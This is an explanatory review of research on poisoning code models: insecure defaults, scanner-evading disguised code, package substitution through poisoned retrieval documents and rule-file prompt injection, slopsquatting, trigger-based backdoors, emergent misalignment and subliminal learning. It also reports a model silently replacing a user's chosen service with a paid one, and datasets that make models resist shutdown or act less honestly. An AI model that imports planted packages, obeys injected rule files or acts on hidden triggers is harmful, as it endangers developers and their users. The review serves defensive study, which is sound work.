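Language models can learn a strong insecure default by accident. Some web servers build a file's location from what a visitor types without checking it properly, which lets the visitor read files the owner never meant to share. *Eradicating the Unseen* (2025) traces a flawed version of this code that had spread widely on GitHub. When the researchers asked popular chatbots to write such a server, 76 of 80 answers were vulnerable. When they asked for a secure version from the start, 56 of 80 answers were still vulnerable. Programmers had copied the mistake from one another for years, and the models learned it from their code without an attacker having to plant it.

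The share of generated code that is vulnerable varies widely with the test. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an early measurement in which about 40% of the programs that GitHub Copilot wrote for risky scenarios were exploitable, and a later one of at least 62% for several models. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) tested eight models on three benchmarks. The average rates were 8.5%, 17.6% and 20.7% for the flaw that each task was designed to reveal, and 13.2%, 37.0% and 33.4% for flaws of any kind. *Hidden in the Comments* (2026) tested ten models on ordinary coding tasks and found that between 1.7% and 5.1% of the outputs were vulnerable.

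The early tests used tasks selected because mistakes are likely, and the latest test did not, so the fall from 40% to under 6% does not measure progress. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* found that some newer models wrote more vulnerable code than older ones from the same family, but it tested only eight models, which is too few to explain why.

Poisoning can be hard to detect even when the baseline rate of vulnerable code is low. For one model in *Hidden in the Comments*, 3.7% of 700 outputs were vulnerable (95% confidence interval 2.5% to 5.4%). A tester would need hundreds of outputs to notice poisoning that doubled this rate. On cryptographic tasks, where the baseline is high, a tester would have to count each type of flaw separately to see that one had become more common.

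In the same paper, when the ten models were explicitly told to write insecure code, between 77.4% and 92.3% of the outputs were vulnerable. The models could evidently write insecure code but mostly didn't on ordinary tasks. Poisoning has to change that default rather than teach a new skill, which may partly explain why it needs so few examples.

### What developers do with planted suggestions

An insecure suggestion does harm only if it ends up in a program. In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023), Oh, Lee and colleagues poisoned a 6.1-billion-parameter model, built it into a code editor, and tested whether professional developers would accept its insecure suggestions. The model suggested insecure code whenever a participant's work included a term the task naturally calls for, such as the name of the encryption function, so nobody had to add anything unusual.

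Thirty developers from three companies wrote code to encrypt social security numbers, query a database and look up an internet address. Ten used a generation tool, which writes a block of code from a description. Ten used a completion tool, which suggests how to continue what the developer has typed. The other ten had no AI tool. The researchers did not tell the developers that the tools were poisoned. The table shows how many in each group accepted the planted code and how many wrote insecure code for any reason.

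| Group and outcome | Fixed encryption key | ECB mode | Unsafe database query | Unsafe system command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation tool, accepted planted code | 9 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Generation tool, insecure in total | 10 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Completion tool, accepted planted code | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Completion tool, insecure in total | 8 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| No tool, insecure in total | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 9 | 2 |

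One participant without a tool did not finish the encryption task, so two of the totals for that group are out of nine.

The tools' effect is clearest in the ECB column. Eight of the ten developers with the generation tool used ECB, compared with three with the completion tool and one without a tool. The tools had almost no effect on the database task because the baseline was already high, with nine of the ten developers without a tool making the same mistake.

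Security specialists also accepted the ECB suggestion. Each group included four specialists, and six of the eight who had a tool accepted ECB, compared with five of the twelve other developers who had one. In the completion group, all three people who accepted it were specialists. The numbers are too small to show that specialists are more easily misled, but they don't suggest that expertise alone would have stopped the attack.

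The study's main weakness is that no group used an unpoisoned assistant. Clean models also suggest ECB and fixed keys, so some of the difference between the groups may come from using an AI tool at all. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes a controlled experiment in which people with an ordinary AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

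Oh and colleagues also surveyed 238 people, mostly students with some paid programming experience. Respondents tended to trust completion tools more than generation tools, but developers in the experiment accepted far more planted code from the generation tool. This is likely because a completion tool has the programmer choose between options one at a time, while a generation tool delivers a finished block in which the programmer has to spot the mistake.

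### Agents that write whole programs

Coding agents create and edit many files, run the program and return the result, so the developer may never look at the line that selects an encryption mode. Agents may also run an attacker's code. Minnich and colleagues warn that poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can cause this, as can poisoned datasets.

A modest shift matters more when a model makes many choices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program involves 20 security choices and the model gets each one wrong 3% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, 46% of programs will contain at least one. If poisoning raises the error rate to 10%, 88% will. In practice the mistakes are not independent. Schuster and colleagues noticed that their model usually suggested the same encryption mode a programmer had chosen earlier in the file. An agent that starts with ECB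 may also use it throughout a program, partly because decryption has to use the same mode as encryption.

There is little direct evidence on how often poisoning would leave a flaw in an agent's finished program. Researchers have measured most of these attacks on single functions or short scripts, and the developer study predates agents. An agent might leave more flaws than those tests suggest because no human is choosing between suggestions, or fewer because it can scan and correct its code before handing it over.

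### Checking the finished code

A developer can check the output without knowing whether anyone has poisoned the model. Static analysis tools examine code without running it and warn about known insecure patterns. They work well for habits such as using ECB or SSLv3, because both appear in the code under a fixed name that a rule can search for. A low iteration count is slightly harder to detect, since the tool has to find the number and compare it with a minimum. For one of the flaws in *TrojanPuzzle*, an existing Semgrep rule found every file in which the insecure code appeared openly.

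Semgrep did less well when Improta used it on a wider range of flaws, catching about 60% of the insecure programs. When 60 of the 1,200 programs in the training set were insecure, it found 35 of them and wrongly flagged 80 safe ones. When 240 were insecure, it found 149 and wrongly flagged 38 safe ones.

The false alarms fell from 91 to 38 as Improta replaced 240 safe programs with insecure ones, so those 240 must have caused 53 of the 91 alarms. Semgrep flagged about 22% of them, compared with about 62% of their insecure versions and only 4% of the other programs. Semgrep is partly detecting risky operations, whether or not the program handles them safely. A developer who sees many such false warnings may start to ignore them.

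Tran and colleagues used the scanner CodeQL both to select insecure training examples and to count insecure outputs. The 90.9% figure therefore includes only outputs that CodeQL flagged and leaves out any flaws it missed. A team that ran CodeQL on its own code would have seen a warning for every output included in the figure. They report that the attack withstood a different scanner, CodeShield.

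An attacker can also disguise the insecure code. Yan and colleagues describe an earlier attack, CodeBreaker, in which a language model rewrites the code until scanners such as Semgrep and CodeQL no longer flag it. They made 300 disguised samples covering 15 flaws and asked language models to find the flaw in each. GPT-4 found it in 36% of the samples written to evade static analysis and 12% of those written to evade GPT-4. GPT-5 mini found it in about 95% of both kinds. When the prompt named the flaw to look for, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.4 found it in 98% to 100% of samples.

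All 300 samples were insecure, so this test did not measure false alarms. The attacker can also use a newer model. In a further experiment, the researchers had GPT-5 write insecure code that it then failed to recognise as insecure.

Another concern about using models as reviewers, raised in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, is that models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes. The results so far suggest that a model is better at finding a mistake than at avoiding it. In *Eradicating the Unseen*, asking the chatbots to secure the code they had just written cut the number of vulnerable answers from 76 of 80 to 42. More than half of the answers were still vulnerable, even though the flaw is well known and nobody had disguised it.

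Both kinds of check look for code that is insecure as written. They have much less to detect if the poisoned habit is to import an unfamiliar library, because the import line is valid and any danger is in the library's own code, which someone else controls.

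## Library and package recommendations

A poisoned coding model can write sound code and still do harm by importing the wrong library. A library is code that someone has published for others to reuse, and a library that a program needs is called a dependency. In Python, the line "import pandas" loads a library for working with tables. If the library isn't on the computer, the developer or coding agent installs it as a package from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public registry where anyone can upload packages.

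Installing a package gives its maintainer a good deal of control. The package's code runs with the same access as the program that imports it, so it can read that program's files, data and passwords. The maintainer can also change the code later through an update. *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (Latendresse, Khatoonabadi and Shihab, 2025) tested six models on 112 Python questions from Stack Overflow. The models' answers imported 87 different libraries, 47 of which come from PyPI rather than with Python itself.

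If poisoning changes which package a model recommends, the new package may be malicious, or so neglected that nobody fixes its security flaws. It may also be a good package from a competitor, which does users little harm but takes customers from the company whose package the model used to recommend.

### How concentrated library choices are

Models already favour a few libraries heavily. In *ImportSnare*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) gave models a comment announcing a machine-learning import and had them complete the line 100 times. DeepSeek-v3 chose sklearn, the import name of the library scikit-learn, in all 100 trials. GPT-4o chose it 89 times and wrote "scikit-learn" another nine times. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model draws its tokens, to zero, so the 100 trials were close to one trial repeated. Higher temperatures made little difference, which is better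 evidence of a strong default.

Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, tested eight models on 525 Python tasks that named no library. Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries in total. The models used NumPy, a library for numerical work, on 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution does not use it. The prompt included an instruction to use an external library, which may have encouraged this, but other wordings produced similar preferences.

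The researchers also asked each model 100 times to start a web server project. Flask appeared in 88% of the responses and its newer rival FastAPI in 9%. These averages obscure differences between models. Five of the eight used Flask every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet used FastAPI more often than Flask (48% to 39%). The models also preferred familiar programming languages. In five projects where speed or memory use made Python a poor choice, it was still the most common language in 23 of the 40 model-project combinations.

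Cloud services show the same pattern. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, tested seven models with 17,014 prompts covering 30 kinds of application, such as speech recognition and cloud hosting. They measured concentration with the Gini index. If n providers appear for some kind of application, and x₁ to xₙ are the numbers of times a model uses each, from least to most, then

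G = Σ (2i − n − 1) xᵢ / (n Σ xᵢ)

G is 0 when a model uses all providers equally and (n − 1)/n when it uses only one. The median was 0.80, which a model with ten providers would reach by using one of them 90% of the time and splitting the other 10% equally among the remaining nine.

Market share does not fully explain these choices. Amazon's services appeared in over 30% of the programs for cloud hosting and Microsoft Azure's in 2%, although Zhang and colleagues cite market shares of 32% and 23%. But market share measures spending, and the proportions may differ in the public code and documentation that models learn from. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash favored Google in 8 of the 15 kinds of application that all three companies serve. Google may have trained the model on more examples of its own services, but we can't tell from the outputs whether it did, or whether it meant to create a preference.

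Models sometimes replace a service the user has already chosen. When the prompts included code that used a particular service, the models switched to another provider in 2.0% of 571,057 responses. In the case that prompted the study, one of the researchers asked Gemini to fix a bug, and it replaced a free speech-recognition tool with a paid Google service. In a user study, 87% of participants did not notice such replacements.

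When a model strongly favours one library, it is harder to change that default by poisoning, because the training data contains many clean examples that use the library. Changing it is also more rewarding for an attacker, since the change affects nearly everyone who asks for that kind of program.

### Poisoned training data

Few published experiments have poisoned training data to change which library a model imports. The clearest is the 2025 distillation study by Chaudhari and colleagues, which targeted Beautiful Soup, a library that extracts data from web pages and is imported as bs4. The training set had 5,000 Python examples, and the poisoned ones imported an invented "bs5" instead. Both the poisoned teacher and its student came to import bs5 in most of their programs, while models trained without the poison never did.

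The poison displaced a very firm default. All eight models that Twist and colleagues tested used Beautiful Soup in every web-scraping program. But replacing bs4 with bs5 is a small change, because bs5 looks like the next version and the rest of the program can stay the same. Moving a model to a competitor's library, with a different name and different commands, might take more poison. The experiment also involved only fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether someone could shift a library default by publishing code on the web before pretraining.

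### Poisoned documents and rule files

An attacker can also change a recommendation at run time, without modifying the model. Some coding assistants search a collection of documentation and code before answering. Ye, Su and Qian planted altered documents in such a collection. The documents recommended a substitute package in what looked like ordinary code comments and contained text that raised their rank in the search results. The table shows how often four of the models then imported the substitute.

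| Real package and substitute | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-r1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| matplotlib, matplotlib_safe (Python) | 67.7% | 9.7% | 19.4% | 25.8% |
| pandas, pandas_v2 (Python) | 36.0% | 38.4% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| requests, requstss (Python) | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| scraper, rsscraper (Rust) | 63.3% | 67.3% | 46.9% | 95.9% |
| uuid, uuid_safe (JavaScript) | 10.3% | 1.3% | 3.8% | 5.1% |

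Success varied widely between packages and models. Misspelled names mostly failed, perhaps because models correct typos, while names that suggested a safer or newer version often worked. Even a package called malware_seaborn appeared in 20% to 53% of programs across six commercial and open models, though these rates appear to be based on only 15 test questions. For matplotlib, success began to rise once the altered documents made up about 0.01% of the collection.

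Attackers can also influence package choice through the rule files, such as AGENTS.md, that tell many coding agents how to work on a project. Developers often download these files from strangers. In *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) hid an instruction in such files to replace one package with another. They built harmless substitutes that worked like the originals and hosted them on a private copy of the package registry.

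The tests covered five packages with five open-weight models of 7 to 31 billion parameters, and counted only tasks on which the agent imported the real package without the attack. Under attack, the agents imported the substitute in 79.3% of these tasks on average. Among tasks where the program also ran correctly without the attack, the program written under attack ran and called the substitute in 67.7%. With a simpler handwritten instruction, the two rates were 15.0% and 11.4%.

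These conditions favoured the attacker because the researchers had refined the instruction on the same agent and model they then attacked, and had turned off the prompts for human approval at each step. They report that the attack also works on other agents and models. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) describes a closely related attack that uses "skills", bundles of instructions that people share to extend what an agent can do.

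None of these run-time attacks changes the model's default, so deleting the rule file or the altered documents is enough to end them.

### Packages that don't exist

A model can also send users to a malicious package when no one has tampered with the model or its training data. Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, an error called package hallucination. In an attack called slopsquatting, someone registers one of these nonexistent names and uploads malicious code, which then reaches anyone who follows the recommendation.

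The standard figures come from a 2024 study of 576,000 code samples by Spracklen and colleagues, which found that at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by open models did not exist. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) found that the usual test inflates such rates. The test counts any name missing from the package registry as invented, including modules that come with Python, such as os and math.

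In their own tests on Python under ordinary settings, the correction lowered the rate from 32.3% to 24.7%, because the old method had rejected valid names in 7.6% of the models' recommendations. With one of the defences they tried, the overestimate grew to 9.4 percentage points. The error depends on how often a model names built-in modules, so subtracting 7.6 points from earlier studies' rates would not correct them.

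Eight open models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters each suggested packages for 4,000 tasks in four programming languages. The corrected overall rate of invented names ranged from 16.1% for Mistral-7B to 47.9% for Qwen-1.5B. In the three model families tested at two sizes, the larger model's rate was 18 to 20 percentage points lower, so today's leading assistants probably have much lower rates than these.

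An attacker needs names that recur, because a name that a model invents only once will catch almost nobody. According to Djire and colleagues, Spracklen's team found that a model often repeats invented names when given the same prompt again. Raj and Sahu (2026) provide further, indirect evidence in *Names Can Hurt*. They ran 300 prompts through an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and checked every package it named. When they flagged a package and had the model try again at a higher temperature, only 28 of 114 retries contained no flagged packages. The rest may have contained the same name or a different one.

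The results varied widely with the wording of the request. After one retry, flagged names remained in 0% to 10% of routine coding tasks, but in up to 73% of prompts written to tempt the model into inventing something. A developer who asks for the newest library for an obscure purpose is therefore at much greater risk than one who asks for help with a spreadsheet.

### How to measure a library default

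To check whether a model's default library has changed, a tester can start with a fixed set of prompts that describe a job without naming a tool. The prompts should cover several kinds of project, because the default can vary between them. *What Fable Actually Chooses*, a study of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, found that the most common tool varied by project type in 13 of 20 categories. The study is by Amplifying, a company that sells such measurements to toolmakers.

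The tester should then run each prompt many times, each in a fresh session, at the temperature users normally get, and without rule files or retrieved documents. The tester should have the model write code instead of asking it for a recommendation. When Twist and colleagues did both, the programming language a model ranked first was the one it used most in only 7 of 40 cases.

The result for each library is the share of responses that import it.

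Suppose a tester runs ten web-server prompts 20 times each on two versions of a model. The old version uses Flask in 170 of the 200 responses, FastAPI in 24 and no library in six. The new version uses Flask in 130, FastAPI in 30, no library in four and a little-known package in the other 36. Flask is still the most common choice, so a test that recorded only the most common choice would miss the little-known package's rise from 0% to 18% of responses. The tester should then check whether those 36 responses are spread over all ten prompts or come from two or three, because a narrow shift calls for different follow-up prompts than a broad one.

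Ordinary model updates also change defaults. In February 2026, Ong and Vikati ran open-ended prompts 2,430 times on three Claude models for *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*. When Amplifying later repeated the prompts on Claude Fable 5, the most common choice changed in 6 of the 19 categories it compared. For caching, which stores results for reuse, the earlier models most often chose the database Redis (42%), while Fable 5 wrote its own code in 57% of cases. Across all categories, the share of custom code rose from 11% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 21.4% with Fable 5.

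Some of these changes are based on few responses. For example, the new favourite for background jobs was chosen in only 5 of 17. But the comparison still shows how much a default can move with no known attack. Even Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, whose training data ends in the same month, chose the same tool on only 80% of 248 shared prompts. A move between two well-known packages is therefore weak evidence of poisoning, but a sudden preference for an obscure one is a reason to investigate where it came from.

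### What package checks catch

The simplest protection is to name the library in the request, so the model doesn't have to choose one. Zhang and colleagues tested this on prompts they had selected partly because models replaced the user's service. Telling the model to keep that service cut replacements from about 30% to 10%. Naming the library helps only users who already know which one they want.

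An organisation can instead keep a list of packages that it has reviewed and have its tools refuse everything else. Such a list would stop bs5 and the planted substitutes, whichever route they came by, but it would also delay useful new packages. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest using the same kind of list to screen training data, with a human reviewing any example that imports an unlisted package, but they did not test this. A list also can't detect a shift from one approved package to another, so it would miss poisoning by a company that wanted a model to favour its own respectable library.

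Checking that a package exists is easier, but it misses any name that an attacker has already registered. About half of the 179 names that Raj and Sahu flagged were already on PyPI. They flagged these with a classifier that relied mostly on how many maintainers a package had and whether it linked to a GitHub page, both of which are easy to fake. Some of the flagged names were innocent confusions between import names and package names. For example, the classifier flagged the PyPI package skimage, which is separate from scikit-image, the library imported as skimage. Latendresse and colleagues found that mismatches between import and package names accounted for most of the 4.6% of libraries they couldn't match to a package.

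Developers can also intervene while the model is writing. In tests by Djire and colleagues, giving the model matching registry entries lowered the average rate of invented names from 29.7% to 18.1%, but raised the rate for JavaScript in seven of the eight models. Always taking the most probable token lowered the average to 25.6%, while a more elaborate method of choosing tokens raised it to 38.0%. Strictly constrained generation would rule out invented names entirely by blocking any token that doesn't continue a name on a list, but the model could still pick the wrong name from the list.

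A real package that an attacker has taken over can pass all of these checks. Its name is correct, it has a long history and many users, and it may well be on the approved list. The model's recommendation hasn't changed, so measuring library shares would not reveal the takeover. Developers can limit the damage by pinning the exact version their program uses, which keeps out a malicious release until someone chooses to update. Pinning also keeps out security fixes, so someone still has to examine each new version before installing it.

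## Shifts caused by data that never states them

The training examples that advertised Gibble or imported bs5 contain the name the attacker wanted the model to use. A model's defaults can also change when no training example contains the new behaviour. Sometimes the model generalises broadly from narrow data, so examples about one subject change its answers about others. In other cases, the data contains traces of the model that wrote it, and a second model learns them in training.

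### Bird names and biographical details

In December 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 outdated names for bird species. According to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's (2026) *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*, the model then behaved as if it were in the 19th century in conversations unrelated to birds. For example, it described the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

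The researchers call this weird generalisation. A list of bird names contains nothing about telegraphs, so the model must have connected the names with the period when people used them. It could instead have learned a narrow rule, to use old names for birds and otherwise answer as before. A reader commenting under Schneier's post suggested that it didn't because its pretraining text includes many 19th-century writers but nobody who writes in a 19th-century style only when naming birds. Fine-tuning may also favour the simpler change over one that needs an exception for everything else.

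A second dataset contained 90 details that match Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. Each detail is harmless and does not identify Hitler by itself. After fine-tuning on them, the model adopted a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned, meaning it behaved harmfully on many subjects. Someone must have chosen those 90 details deliberately, but a developer might cause a shift like the one from the bird names by accident, by fine-tuning a model on an old natural history book.

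Betley and colleagues also used the effect to plant backdoors. They trained a model on the benevolent goals of the robot in the film *Terminator 2*. The model adopted the murderous goals of the first film's robot when told that the year was 1984, the year that film came out. This attack has a trigger, but the training data contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

### From insecure code to general misconduct

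Earlier in 2025, Betley and colleagues found a related effect, which they named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned several models on conversations in which the assistant supplied code with security vulnerabilities. As *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts, the models learned to write insecure code and also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

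Models did not become misaligned in two control conditions. In the first, the researchers trained them on secure code, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause misalignment. In the second, they trained them on insecure code presented as educational, so misalignment seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant, not just on whether the code is insecure. An assistant that gives a student a flawed program to study is being helpful, but a model trained to slip the same flaw into a customer's program could learn that it is the sort of assistant that harms people.

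*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up in which Soligo and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the original model's output probabilities. The resulting model was misaligned only in the subject of its training data. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty and tends to produce broad misalignment.

The broad change is a drawback for an attacker who wants only to plant a coding flaw, because users are more likely to notice a hostile assistant than a weak encryption mode. It also means that developers who test only the subject of the fine-tuning data can miss most of the data's effects.

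### How well people can predict such effects

Until recently, researchers knew of only a few dozen datasets with surprising effects. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, automated the search for more. They chose eight behaviours, such as recommending self-harm and resisting shutdown. Their software then searched for sets of about 150 ordinary-looking questions and answers that would make a small model more likely to show these behaviours. It fine-tuned the model on each candidate set and measured the result. Other models judged whether the set looked natural and whether a reader could foresee its effect.

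The search produced 6,575 datasets, and many of them also affected models of other families and sizes. When machine-learning researchers read 64 of them and tried to pick out a behaviour that each would cause, they were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right 86% of the time.

Even small effects could be included in the collection. A dataset qualified if training on it raised the behaviour's frequency above the untrained model's 95% confidence interval and the behaviour appeared in at least three responses. The search also favoured datasets whose effects other models had failed to predict, so people would probably be better at predicting the effects of ordinary data. But unexpected effects also occur in datasets that weren't found through such a search. Ye and colleagues cite a dataset of business skills that Anthropic used to train Claude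 Opus 4.7. Anthropic later found that the dataset had made the model less honest.

### Numbers from a model that loves owls

In all of these cases, a person could in principle work out the effect from what the data means. Cloud and colleagues described a stranger effect in 2025. Their paper has since appeared in Nature, according to Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*.

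The experiment is a form of distillation, with a teacher model and a student. For example, the researchers instruct the teacher to love owls and then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers. They fine-tune the student, a fresh copy of the same original model, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names the owl.

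The effect, called subliminal learning, can be very strong. When Feng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 25,800 number lists generated by a teacher model with a preference for cats, one version of the student named the cat as its favourite animal in 87% of answers. Students also mention the animal when responding to everyday requests, such as writing a short story.

Researchers have transferred preferences through code and written reasoning as well as numbers. Students have also picked up traits other than animal preferences, including misalignment from misaligned teachers. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* reports that a preference for a particular answer letter in multiple-choice questions passed to students in seven of eight models. The shifts ranged from under 0.2 percentage points to about 10, so transfer can be real but too small to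 matter.

### Why a shared starting model helps

Cloud and colleagues proved a simplified version of the result. Suppose the teacher and the student start from the same weights, and one small training step d gives the teacher its trait. For any input, let J be the matrix that records how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's output then differs from the original model's by about Jd. If the student takes one small step to bring its own output closer to the teacher's, its weights change by

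s = η JᵀJd,

where η sets the size of the step. The overlap between the two changes is

d · s = η |Jd|² ≥ 0.

The student's step s therefore never points away from the teacher's step d, and it points partly in the same direction unless the teacher's output on the input shows no difference from the original model's (Jd = 0). Since d reduced the teacher's error on whatever taught it the trait, s also reduces that error if the changes are small enough. The input can be anything, including a list of numbers.

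If the student starts from different weights, its own matrix replaces Jᵀ, and the overlap can be positive, negative or zero. The theory therefore requires the student and teacher to start from the same weights, or very similar ones.

The proof covers only one small training step, while real students take thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested longer training on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned digits from labelled images. The student started with the same weights the teacher had before training, and learned only to copy the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Without training on any digits, the student classified 55.3% of test digits correctly on average over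 100 runs, compared with about 10% for guessing.

At each step, the researchers compared the direction that would help the student copy the noise outputs with the direction that would help it recognise digits. The two overlapped on 78% of steps, but only slightly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075 (1 would mean identical directions). When the researchers removed this overlap from every step, the student copied the teacher as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10.1%. Its earlier accuracy had evidently built up from many small changes in a consistent direction.

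The proof fits language models less neatly. Students usually train only on the tokens the teacher sampled, not on its full probabilities. When the teacher is only instructed to love owls, its weights are the same as the original model's, so there is no training step d for the student to follow.

### What the student picks up

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation that covers teachers with such instructions. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of intermediate values called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers added to the activations to push the output towards some trait. The researchers averaged the difference between the model's activations with and without the animal instruction, and found that adding this average to the activations had much the same effect as the instruction.

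Fine-tuning on the numbers moved the student's activations in nearly the same direction. When the researchers cancelled the vector while the teacher wrote its numbers, students acquired almost none of the preference. Cancelling the change in a trained student removed more than half of the effect. Among 16 animals, students tended to learn a preference for those whose vector could change the original Qwen model's preference (correlation 0.75). Four animals' vectors had no effect on the model, and its students learned none of those four preferences.

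The same account explains why transfer between different models is difficult. Two models can both have a direction for "cat", but that direction affects each model's choice of numbers differently. Shifting along its own cat direction therefore does little to help a student built on another model predict the teacher's numbers.

Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* looked for the signal in the numbers themselves. It points out that a model has far more tokens than internal dimensions, so raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of some unrelated tokens, which may include particular numbers. But *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* found that a preference can transfer without this entanglement. It traced the effect to a small set of positions in the text where teachers with different preferences would have written different tokens. Leaving those positions out of training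 removed most of the effect.

### How reliably subliminal learning occurs

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the effect depends on fine-tuning with LoRA. In their experiments, transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they updated all the weights. Feng and colleagues traced the peak at intermediate ranks to the use of a single learning rate, which was too low for the lowest ranks. With a suitable learning rate for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the preference most strongly.

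The effect can also occur with full fine-tuning, but it takes more data. Fully fine-tuned students named the cat in only 3% of answers after training on 25,800 number lists, but acquired a strong preference for it after training on 500,000. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) likewise achieved transfer without LoRA, using teachers steered with a vector instead of an instruction. It also transferred preferences for specific multi-word phrases, which had not worked with instructed teachers.

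Feng and colleagues think that constraints such as LoRA push the student towards simple changes, and that a general liking for cats is simpler than memorising thousands of lists. This resembles the explanation for the bird names. It also means that limiting how far fine-tuning moves a model, a common precaution, can backfire. Such a limit kept misalignment narrow in Soligo and colleagues' experiment, but several limits of this kind made subliminal learning stronger.

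Nief and colleagues also found that the effect weakens when the system prompt, the text a developer places before every conversation, is changed or removed after training. They trained a Qwen model, with Qwen's standard system prompt in place, on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. At the most effective rank, the student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers with the same prompt, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt. A student trained under a system prompt for ChatGPT named the wolf in up to 97.9% of answers under that prompt, and in about 1% under Qwen's.

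The standard prompt works like a trigger that nobody planted. The developer's software adds it automatically, so all ordinary users of the product would trigger the shift. An auditor who tested the model with a different prompt could miss it.

The teacher and student also don't strictly need to share a starting model. Feng and colleagues trained a Llama model on a million number lists from a cat-loving Qwen teacher. The Llama model then named the cat in a few percent of answers, compared with none of 1,000 before training. Qwen students trained on the same lists did so in 57% to 80%. An attacker who relied on number lists would therefore want to know which model the victim was going to train.

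### Phantom Transfer

*Phantom Transfer* (February 2026, since revised) removes most of that restriction by using ordinary text. The researchers told a teacher model to favour some entity and keep its answers short, then gave it general instructions, such as requests to explain a term or write a poem. They removed answers that mentioned or hinted at the entity, using search patterns and a language model as a judge. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be concise. Typical answers converted a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit or defined a technical term in three words.

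Student models from different families than the teacher favoured the target entity after fine-tuning on this data. The researchers asked each student 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favourite country" and counted how often it named the target. The table shows results for two targets, Ronald Reagan and Catholicism, with Gemma-3-12B as the teacher.

| Student model | Reagan | Catholicism |
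|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 78% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96% | 12% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6% | 38% |

Students trained on concise answers from a teacher with no favourite scored at or near zero. The researchers trained the two GPT models on larger datasets than they used for the other three, after randomly discarding a tenth of the examples. They also tested two more targets. For the United Kingdom, GPT-4.1 scored 50% and GPT-4.1 mini 36%; for Stalin, they scored 33% and 59% respectively.

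No model in the table was consistently resistant or consistently vulnerable. Qwen3 had the highest rate for Reagan and the lowest for Catholicism, while Gemma 4 had the lowest rate for Reagan and about the same rate as Llama for Catholicism. Being related to the teacher did not strengthen the shift much either. Gemma 4, the student closest to the teacher in name, scored only 6% on Reagan, or about three answers out of 50. An attacker could not have predicted this pattern and would have had to test each combination of model and topic.

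In a wider test, the researchers built datasets for 30 public figures and trained Gemma 3 models of three sizes on them. The trained models named many of the figures more often, and the share of figures named more often rose with model size. In the smaller models, the increase tended to be larger for figures the model already treated favorably.

How a model is fine-tuned also affects the size of the shift. The researchers used LoRA with a rank of 8 for the runs on open models. When Feng and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on the Catholicism data, it named Catholicism in 54% of answers at that rank, 26% at rank 256 and 14% after full fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues found a difference in the same direction for planted words in poems.

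### The effect of open-ended prompts

*Phantom Transfer* sorted the instructions by how many different good answers each allows, from one for a sum to a great many for a story. A Gemma 3 student trained on 5,000 answers to the most open-ended instructions named Catholicism more than 50% of the time. With 5,000 answers to moderately open-ended instructions, the rate stayed below 20%. Presumably, a teacher can express more of its preference when it has more freedom in how to answer. Similarly, the attacks on poems worked better than those on tightly specified stories.

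Answers to closed questions still contributed something, since answers to open-ended instructions worked better when combined with them than with clean answers. The closed answers may also carry a faint trace of the preference. Or they may carry none, and the combination may have worked better only because clean answers pull the model in the opposite direction.

Every example in the main tests' training sets was poisoned. Clean examples weaken the attack, whose success depended on the poison rate, so the threat depends partly on what other data a developer uses. A developer who downloaded a single file to make a model more concise would reproduce the main tests' conditions by training on that file alone, but not by mixing it into a large collection.

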